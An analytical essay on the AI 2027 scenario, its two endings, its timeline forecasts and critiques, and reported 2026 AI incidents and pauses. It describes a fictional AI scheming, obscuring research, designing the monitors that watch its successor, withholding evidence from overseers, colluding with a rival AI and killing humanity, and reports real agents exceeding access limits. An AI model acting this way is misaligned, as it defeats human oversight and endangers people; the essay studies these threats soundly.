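Inconclusive evidence can still justify considerable alarm. Suppose the researchers began with a 10% suspicion that Agent-4 was scheming, and that the noise result and the probe results are each three times as likely if it is scheming than if it isn't. If the two are independent, the odds that it is scheming rise from 1:9 to 9:9, or 50%. The clean tests offer little reassurance, because the third finding shows that a schemer would pass them.

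AI 2027 argues fairly well that evidence of scheming would be ambiguous, but it doesn't argue that anyone would find such evidence in the first place. In another footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they find it "very plausible" that nobody would catch the scheming, because Agent-4 is somewhat superhuman by then and they don't know how hard a real company would look. If nobody caught it, there would be no vote and no slowdown ending, but the race ending could still happen much as written.

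### Six votes to four

OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to suspend Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but their rival DeepCent is only two months behind. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House, which also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

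The concerned researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on a model that may be working against it. Their opponents reply that nobody has proved this, and that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government attacked the Chinese project or reached a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes continuing at almost full speed, with more safety training and better monitoring.

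In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, so the endings differ by two people's votes. The slowdown ending attributes the result to public pressure and the members' own fears, but the race ending has just as much of both before the vote. AI 2027 therefore doesn't explain why the vote would go one way or the other, and the two endings are best read as a claim that the decision could be close.

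Whether it is reasonable to continue depends on what the committee would gain by stopping. Suppose stopping lowered the chance of a takeover by 20 percentage points and raised the chance of Chinese dominance by 40. Stopping would then be the better choice if a takeover were more than twice as bad. Members who want to continue would have to argue that stopping would reduce the chance of a takeover by less than that, or that DeepCent would soon build an equally dangerous AI, so an American pause would achieve little. The slowdown ending gives the second argument some support, because DeepCent's model does turn out to be misaligned. But if that argument is right, falling behind would mostly change which company lost control of its AI, instead of giving China's leaders the control over the future that OpenBrain's leaders fear.

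People in the story use OpenBrain's lead to justify racing, whatever its size. In October, they consider a two-month lead too small to risk. In November of the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind and China offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. By then, quick retraining and a change to the Spec have made the warning signs go away. The company takes this as success, although Agent-4 has only become more cautious.

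### What the slowdown ending needs

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks its shared memory, so that half a million copies have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past work and find that the copies contradict one another. When OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to understand the inner workings of neural networks and had kept this to itself, it shuts Agent-4 down.

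People can take away Agent-4's means of coordinating only if it submits. Agent-4 has been running the company's cybersecurity, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it could probably take over some of the servers it runs on. Yet it doesn't escape or sabotage anything important when people start restricting it. It may reason that open resistance would prove the researchers right, but a system that expects to be shut down has less and less to lose by resisting.

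OpenBrain next builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. It makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is much the same as Agent-4's, but people can see what it is thinking. The researchers then try many training methods, read the resulting models' thoughts, and keep the methods that produce the intended goals. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and still reasons readably.

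This ending depends on two things going right. The AI's written thoughts have to be honest, but researchers who keep whichever version has the cleanest thoughts may also favour versions that don't write everything down. Researchers also have to find a working method within about three months, in a field where Kokotajlo and colleagues say nobody agrees on what is safe. They acknowledge that the ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions.

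Safer-3's reasoning is again unreadable to people, but Safer-2 can follow it, and each later model is supposed to vouch for the next. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving the right goals, the chance of five in a row preserving them would be about 77%. By Safer-4, the AIs have written most of the safety case themselves, and the researchers know they would not find out about a mistake until it was too late.

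A good outcome also depends on favorable politics. Slowing down erases OpenBrain's lead, and the company recovers only because the President uses emergency powers to sell it most of the computing power of five American rivals, whose leaders accept this without going to court. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. Later, China's misaligned AI secretly bargains with Safer-4 behind its government's back, and people come out ahead because Safer-4, the stronger of the two, happens to be loyal. A committee of perhaps ten to twenty people is in control, and AI 2027 leaves open whether they ever give that power back. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe this path as muddling through with the help of luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

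The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. Humanity survives in this ending mainly because of the return to readable reasoning, which the extra time allows.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

Real companies faced smaller versions of OpenBrain's choice in 2026, and some of them paused training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the RL training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned RL run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

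OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests, according to a newspaper report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

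In AI 2027, OpenBrain never releases Agent-4, and the danger comes from using it inside the company, so cancelling a release would not help. OpenAI's September pause covers internal use and is close to what OpenBrain's safety team asks for. OpenAI announced it without waiting for a government committee. The pause counts against the idea that a leading company would never stop while rivals are close.

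OpenAI also had much clearer evidence than OpenBrain does. OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company and crossed boundaries that anyone could understand, whereas Agent-4 does its work, passes its tests and harms nobody before the vote. The 2026 pauses are therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond to suspicious probe readings. OpenAI also decides for itself when its new safeguards are good enough to resume, and in the race ending OpenBrain's leaders persuade themselves that their own safeguards are good enough.

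Anthropic's change of policy in February fits the story better. *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company in OpenBrain's position, with a rival two months behind, could easily decide that its lead wasn't significant. Anthropic's later pause shows that it could still stop some training for a few weeks, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up its best model.

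In AI 2027, the worried researchers are a handful of people inside one company. In July 2026, over 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A joint request from employees of rival companies is harder to dismiss as an attempt to hold back a competitor, which is how AI 2027 portrays calls for regulation from OpenBrain's competitors.

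The American government's response provides weaker oversight than the fictional Oversight Committee, which has the authority to stop Agent-4. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

Relations with China look somewhat better than in the story, where American diplomats ignore Chinese overtures before the crisis. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help if both sides found signs of a misaligned AI. But it neither limits what either side may train nor lets either check on the other, so it would not remove OpenBrain's main reason for continuing.

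### A slowdown agreed in advance

The AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project published their own answer to that problem, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It describes a course called Plan A, which the team recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when the team thinks it would otherwise arrive. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, AIs negotiate the deal between the two countries only after superintelligence exists.

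In Plan A, AI development continues, but several companies in several countries approach superintelligence slowly under a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. In their introduction to an interview with him, Rodriguez and Cox describe a cautious decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, while the economy still grows very fast.

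AI 2027 had already discussed how two countries that distrust each other could verify such a deal. The simplest way is to switch off the chips and send inspectors to check. Each side would probably hide some chips, though, and a secret site with 5% of the old computing power could do research about 5% as fast. Over ten years that adds up to half a year of progress at the old pace, which could be decisive if everyone else had stood still. Alternatively, the large datacenters could keep running under monitoring devices that both sides helped design. Small hidden sites would then struggle to catch up, which is an argument for a slowdown over a complete halt.

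Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefer a halt. Their proposed agreement, also led by the United States and China, would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development can continue safely, but would let people keep using AI applications that are already safe. A halt demands less of alignment research, since nobody has to keep each new model safe while building the next. But it has to last until somebody solves the alignment problem, however long that takes.

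Most critics of AI 2040 doubt its politics more than its engineering. Semafor compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. A reader of the announcement objects that the plan needs politicians to accept the AI safety community's view of the race by 2028, and asks why a government that held that view wouldn't take over the AI companies.

According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, *AI 2040* gives Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening and the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Spread evenly, that is roughly 6% a year. Friedman argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy requires. He also thinks *AI 2040* mistakes a shared interest for a workable bargain. Both countries may prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each may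 like it even better if only the other slows down, so a deal holds only if each side expects to do worse by cheating.

The plan's openness and inspections are meant to expose cheating early. They help only if the other side then responds, and a government that caught its rival cheating would face much the same choice as the Oversight Committee. It would have more time than the two months OpenBrain had, if the deal had kept both sides well short of superintelligence. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a more sympathetic essay, treats the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without fearing that the other is cutting corners. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen.

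## How fast the story runs, and how its dates have held up

The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has to decide quickly because OpenBrain's AIs do about a year's worth of research on algorithms every week. At that speed, which OpenBrain reaches in September 2027, if the safety team takes three months to determine a model's goals, the company will have done more than twelve years' worth of ordinary research in the meantime, and the model may be obsolete. The speed also means that a company loses more progress by pausing. In August 2027, a two-month pause would give up about four years' worth of ordinary research.

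A takeover doesn't need this speed. In the continual learning story of 2026, people hand over control over several years. But slower progress gives people more chances to notice that a model has the wrong goals and to train a different one. OpenBrain's researchers lose those chances during 2027. By June, they wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress. When they suggest an experiment, the AIs often reply that they tested the idea three weeks ago and it looked unpromising. By September, the staff know the AIs' work about as well as a board of directors knows its company's daily work.

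### The R&D progress multiplier

*AI 2027* tracks this acceleration with an R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster the company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. A multiplier of 1.5 means that one week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run.

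AI 2027 has OpenBrain running 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up thirtyfold. This makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, because experiments still need chips and somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running. That skill, called research taste, is hard to train because the feedback takes so long to arrive.

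| Date in the scenario | Multiplier for algorithms | Overall speed of AI progress | State of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 | Agent-1 assists human researchers |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 | Each researcher manages a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 | AI does all the coding |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute |
| August 2027 | 25 | 13 | AIs dominate the research |
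| September 2027 | 50 | 25.5 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human |

The overall speedup is lower than the multiplier because AI also improves when companies use more computing power, and the multiplier doesn't apply to that. *AI 2027* attributes about half of normal progress to algorithms and half to computing power. If an ordinary year brings one unit of progress, a multiplier of 10 raises the contribution from algorithms from 0.5 to 5 units. Computing power still adds 0.5, so the total is 5.5 units, which *AI 2027* rounds to fivefold. The other figures in that column come from the same calculation.

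A high multiplier can't last forever, because it describes the speed of research, not how much is left to discover. *AI 2027* uses the example of a training cost that halves every year under human research. If the multiplier jumped to 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AIs would run out after 18 to 37 days. Fast research leads to superintelligence only if enough improvements remain to be found.

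### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The race ending has four capability milestones:

- **Superhuman coder, March 2027:** an AI that can do the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
- **Superhuman AI researcher, August 2027:** the same for every intellectual task in AI research, including choosing experiments.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher, November 2027:** an AI vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher.
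- **Artificial superintelligence, December 2027:** the same lead over people at every intellectual task.

For each step, the team estimated how long it would take if only people worked on the software, then adjusted for how much AI would speed up the work. A step that would take people four years takes just under five months if AI makes the work 10 times faster throughout. The later milestones depend heavily on the first, because AI that arrives late also starts speeding up research late.

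### titotal's critique of the timeline forecast

*AI 2027* based its date for the superhuman coder partly on a METR measurement called the time horizon. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. According to *AI 2027*, the time horizon for coding doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The *AI 2027* team extended this trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. They also built a second, more complicated forecast, which they preferred.

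In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The most serious objection concerned a "superexponential" (faster than exponential) curve, which the forecasters gave a weight of roughly 40%. The curve starts at a time horizon of 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

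The first *n* doublings then take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total. Turned into a formula for the horizon *H* after *t* months, this gives:

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

On this curve, the horizon takes 29 months to double ten times, from 15 minutes to about 250 hours of work, compared with 45 months at a constant rate. After 45 months the curve's horizon becomes infinite, because infinitely many doublings fit into that time. This takes 45 months whether the AI starts with a horizon of 15 minutes or one nanosecond.

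The choice of 10% therefore matters a great deal. At 7% the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months, and at 15% after 30. The original forecast included no uncertainty in this number and little justification for it. One of the arguments for the curve supported the opposite conclusion. The team had pointed out that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but that would make recent progress look faster than it really was. Eli Lifland, who built the forecast with a colleague, agreed to remove the argument.

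A second problem was how the forecast modelled AI's help with AI research. It applied this speed-up to every curve, so even the one labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially. titotal ran the calculation backwards and got a research speed for 2022 of about 0.6 times normal, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. Yet one of the forecasters estimated that AI had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster since 2022.

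AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, traced this to a bug. The multiplier was supposed to rise from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway there, the code set it to the geometric mean of those numbers, √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the calculation only to the part of each number above 1, which would have given 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87. The forecast therefore assumed far too much help from AI long before the superhuman coder arrived. Fixing this bug alone delayed the median date by nine months.

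The preferred forecast also had problems. It was supposed to start from results on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. The team fitted a curve to those results, but the code used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. They replied that the curve had informed their judgement, and rewrote the explanation to make this clear. A widely shared graph of the time horizon in AI 2027 came from neither forecast, but was a simplified illustration with its own bug, for which the team apologized. They also said that the mistaken curve was steeper in 2025 than a typical run of the real forecast, so new results had looked less favourable to the team than they should have.

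Even without the errors, METR's 11 data points were too few to show which curve was right. titotal drew six curves from them, with different rationales. Some put the arrival of a superhuman coder in 2026, METR's own straight-line extension put it between 2031 and 2035, and one levelled off before ever reaching it. These curves, none of which was a prediction, showed that the date depended mostly on which one the forecaster chose.

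The team accepted this point but still defended superexponential growth, and said they should have given it more weight. They mainly argue that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If AI gets there with finite computing power and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argue that very long tasks depend mainly on planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can do these well enough for a thousand-year project may need little more to handle a two-thousand-year one.

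These arguments support faster growth eventually, but they are weak evidence that it begins with 15-minute tasks. Lifland later used what he called rough intuition to estimate how hard it is to get from one task length to the next, without looking at the effect on the forecast. He concluded that the original curve bent too sharply for short tasks and not sharply enough for long ones. In a comment, titotal also asked what would cause the growth near the end. On the original curve, an AI would take about five weeks to go from tasks requiring a thousand years of work to tasks requiring ten thousand, too short a time for its chips, data or developers to change much.

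These fixes, along with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own, moved the median of the simpler forecast from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecast chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The team paid both critics $500, but argued that adjusting a flawed forecast is better than relying on intuition alone. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* argues that anyone who takes extreme uncertainty seriously, as titotal advises, should accept a real chance of AGI within our lifetimes.

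This leaves 2027 possible, but the modelling supports that year much less than it seemed to. The revised 30% still depends on how much weight the forecasters chose to give each curve. One commenter on the critique suggested reading the forecast as a check that the team's views didn't contradict known trends, and it is much more useful for that than for predicting a date.

### Grading the predictions

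By early 2026, the team could compare the scenario with actual events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated the pace of progress on each measurable prediction as a percentage of the scenario's pace. They grouped the predictions into categories and combined them in several ways, which gave overall estimates between 58% and 66%. Their headline figure was about 65%. In July 2026 they added a note that newer data suggested about 75%.

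The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, but the scenario had predicted that a company would be worth that much in June. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that no company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, though they were very unsure of this. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including coding agents that worked more independently and personal assistants that few people used.

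At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid progress it places in 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for that gave a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The grade depends on choices the graders made. For example, METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph that the team had shared. Progress was therefore either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on the comparison. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose an overall method that gave a lower grade than counting each prediction separately, which would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%.

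In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from an earlier estimate of 65%. It had also stopped counting the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, including the SWE-bench prediction, one of the clearest misses. Removing old predictions is a reasonable way to measure the current pace, but the rise from 65% therefore doesn't come only from faster progress. The scenario's largest measurable error was about how much the public would care about AI, and the team now wonders whether it chose the wrong survey to measure this.

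The same update found that the scenario's "Coding Automation" section, on early 2026, had held up very well, but that the section on mid-2026 had done worse. As far as the team could tell, China had not merged its AI projects under government control, although its models seemed to be about seven months behind, close to the predicted six. The team also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security the scenario gives OpenBrain by then, because neither company was secure against its own AI agents.

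AI 2027 also cites Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario as a track record. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted written chains of thought, better results from letting models compute for longer, American controls on chip exports, and $100 million training runs. The team admits he got many things wrong. The record is good, but it covers only one person's forecasts and doesn't extend to AGI.

Independent graders would make these comparisons more convincing. Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders test influential forecasts as thoroughly as people test climate models, including by systematically comparing predictions with results. The AI Futures Project makes this easier by publishing its predictions and grades in a spreadsheet. But the people who wrote the scenario still decide how to measure its accuracy fairly, and Kokotajlo uses the resulting pace to adjust his new forecasts.

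### How the dates have moved

Even when it was published, *AI 2027* ran somewhat faster than its team expected. Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, 2027 was the mode, or most likely year, but their medians were later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. If somebody gives 2027 a 20% chance and each later year a little less, 2027 is their most likely year even though they think the event will probably happen later. The team added a note about this to the website in November 2025 to correct misunderstandings.

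| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The milestone changed along the way from a superhuman coder to an automated coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland calls this milestone somewhat easier to reach, so comparing the dates slightly understates the delay during 2025.

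AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the move back towards earlier dates. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

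The forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August 2026. The AI Futures Project had added two methods that don't rely on time horizons, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He adopted the model's date almost unchanged, moving it one month earlier because of the pace of *AI 2027*. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

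The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but they admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fit their existing views. Lifland saw the results of a simplified version before choosing some of his inputs.

The August update also makes clear that the dates assume AI progress as fast as is technically feasible, an assumption earlier forecasts had left vague. Under this assumption, a government or company could delay the event by slowing its research without making the forecast wrong. Anyone using these dates to predict when the event will happen therefore has to add their own estimate of such delays.

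### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The August forecast relies most on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's simple version starts from an uplift of 2, assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and treats an uplift of 20 as the level of an automated coder. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

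His starting figure is a compromise between very different estimates. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because some participants had to work without AI, which made people who expected it to help them less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated that AI made research labour at AI companies about 1.7 times as productive. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, employees' estimates had a geometric mean of 4.

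With the rest of Kokotajlo's assumptions unchanged, the choice among these estimates matters a great deal:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Time until an uplift of 20 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | 13 months | Autumn 2027 |

The growth rate is also uncertain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean the part above 1 doubled roughly every two months. But the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so they aren't strictly comparable. The later survey also concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly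 because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. Employees may well overestimate how much their own product helps them, but Kokotajlo points out that a constant bias wouldn't explain the increase.

Coding uplift differs from the R&D progress multiplier. As at OpenBrain, programmers who work twice as fast may speed up algorithmic progress by much less than a factor of two, because they still have to choose experiments well and wait for the results. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario, they found AI's contribution to research behind schedule. Their estimates for the end of 2025 were similar to what they had originally assumed for the scenario's start, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025.

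Some evidence suggests that AI is also improving at choosing experiments. According to Halstead, preliminary results from P-Zero Research show Claude Opus 5 matching human experts in research taste, which he took as a reason to expect earlier dates. But the test uses tasks whose answers can be checked. Much of what makes a research direction good becomes clear only after months of work, which is why OpenBrain finds taste hard to train.

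Researchers at AI companies have also kept predicting that AI will soon automate their work, and some expect this sooner than the AI Futures Project does. The team gives these predictions some weight but not much, because many other researchers disagree. The companies have the best evidence. Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in capability is AI speeding up AI research, and they recommend that companies measure this in a standard way. They also expect companies to be reluctant to share the results, which could help competitors or attract regulators.

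So far, the evidence shows AI helping with research, but not the tenfold or fiftyfold acceleration that makes OpenBrain so hard to supervise. The time from automated coding to superintelligence matters at least as much to the takeover story as the date when it begins. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for that period was about a year and Lifland's was about two. Very fast progress is less likely in the August model because a company has to spend time training a new AI system before it can benefit from better algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland both expect the period to be shorter than it is in the model, and Lifland's main reason is that AI would also speed up the design and production of chips.

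## How the AI defeats humanity, and whether it could

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI gains control mostly by being useful and uses force only when nobody can resist. People lose their last real chance to stop it around the end of 2027, and it kills them in mid-2030. But an AI might be able to take control without wanting to kill anybody, and either event could happen much later than 2030, so the claims about takeover, killing and timing each need their own support.

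### From the committee's vote to 2030

After the 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4, OpenBrain has it design a successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 now has to give a more capable system the goals it intends, which its own makers failed to do. It knows as little about how to do this as human researchers do, but it has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed. Its own drives are a jumble, and it isn't sure which to pass on, so it postpones that decision and designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and removing threats.

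When people ask about the research, Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing answers, because a clear explanation might help them align it. In November 2027 it comes to understand how its own network works and rewrites much of it as readable, though very long, computer code, creating Agent-5. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5 with a shared memory and has Agents 2, 3 and 4 watch them. Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete, Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system.

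Agent-5 then wins people's trust through office politics. It reads the company's messages, works out what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop, and makes sure none appears. By December, powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult it, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. It brokers favours between them and slants its advice. It could perhaps stage a coup now, but it waits because people could probably still switch it off.

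In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and it manages the economic upheaval so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, recognizes what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two agree to support each other against humans, and each persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments create special economic zones where AIs direct factory construction, at first by giving detailed instructions to human workers. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

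The two AIs propose a peace deal in 2029. Both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want everyone to flourish but actually pursues a compromise between the two misaligned AIs' goals. People get cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income, and they trust the AI more with every week without treachery. By early 2030 the robot economy has run out of room. Consensus-1 builds around inhabited areas for about three months, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

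### Which parts have arguments behind them

The team give reasons for several of these events in fold-out boxes beside the story, but not for the last one.

| Event | Reasons the team give | What they only narrate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 builds Agent-5 | An AI that understands a network can redesign it, while ordinary training only makes small changes | Agent-4 manages this in about a month |
| Agent-5 gains trust | Ordinary lobbying would be enough | Nobody finds convincing evidence against it |
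| The AIs make a deal | A shared successor can bind two sides that distrust each other | DeepCent-2 prefers this to a deal with people |
| Robots build an economy | Comparisons with wartime industry, car factories and living things | The economy runs out of room by 2030 |
| Consensus-1 kills humanity | People are in the way | Nearly everything else |

The team think the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, because the committee has already decided that things are probably fine and is worried about China. They don't claim that a superintelligence could talk anybody into anything. This step therefore depends less on how persuasive Agent-5 is than on whether it can keep damaging evidence from the committee for months.

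According to the argument about the deal, neither side can trust the other to keep a promise, but they don't have to if both replace their AIs with one they have designed together. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it must fight its rival while 30% of its own infrastructure runs AIs that are loyal to the treaty. This works only for those who can reliably give a superintelligence the goals they choose. In the race ending, the AIs have learned to do this and people haven't, so the AIs can make binding agreements that people can't join.

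One reader, GideonF, questioned whether the AIs would side with each other, since one might do better by offering to defeat its rivals for humanity in exchange for, say, 80% of all future resources. Another reader, Thane Ruthenis, answered that people could neither check nor enforce such a bargain, so the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. But an AI might still want human help during a close fight with a rival. The race ending rules this out by having the AIs agree early, before either has much reason to bid for human support.

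### Could the AI win?

In the essay "AI as Normal Technology", computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. A highly intelligent system can still have no money, machinery or legal authority. They reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future", in a passage quoted in the reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Narayanan expects even transformative AI to have its effects slowly, according to Harvard's announcement of his talk, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

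This is partly because technologies spread in stages. In an example from a Jotwell review, creating a new language model is an invention, building a better legal research tool with it is an innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Each later stage needs the cooperation of other people, who can refuse or set conditions.

The strongest argument that AIs could defeat humanity is that people may hand them the power to do it. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes the takeover Christiano considers most likely, in which AIs already run factories and datacenters, write most code and handle most investments before anything goes wrong. They would also fight any wars and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. Christiano thinks they would quite likely succeed if they all wanted to disempower humanity. He expects AIs to reach this position even in futures that turn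 out well, so he finds the claim that they would want to take over more striking than the claim that they could.

Christiano accepts the distinction between intelligence and power in his reply, and the race ending also reflects it. In December 2027 of that scenario, Agent-5 is far cleverer than anyone alive, but it holds back because people could unplug it. The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore mostly about how quickly and how carefully people would give such a system control of things that matter.

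It also matters whether AIs in so many different jobs would turn against people together. They might if companies trained them in similar ways on similar data. Most of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were copies of one model, and they joined forces readily, but this is weak evidence that AIs from rival companies, with different owners and tasks, would do the same.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that defences would improve too. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he grants the story's assumptions about AI progress for the sake of argument but questions its ending. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with protective equipment by then. He also wants people to have AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. He prefers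 defences that make everybody harder to harm over powerful systems that hunt for attackers, since a hostile AI could take those systems over. He adds that humanity can avoid extinction without fully defeating an attack, as long as many people survive.

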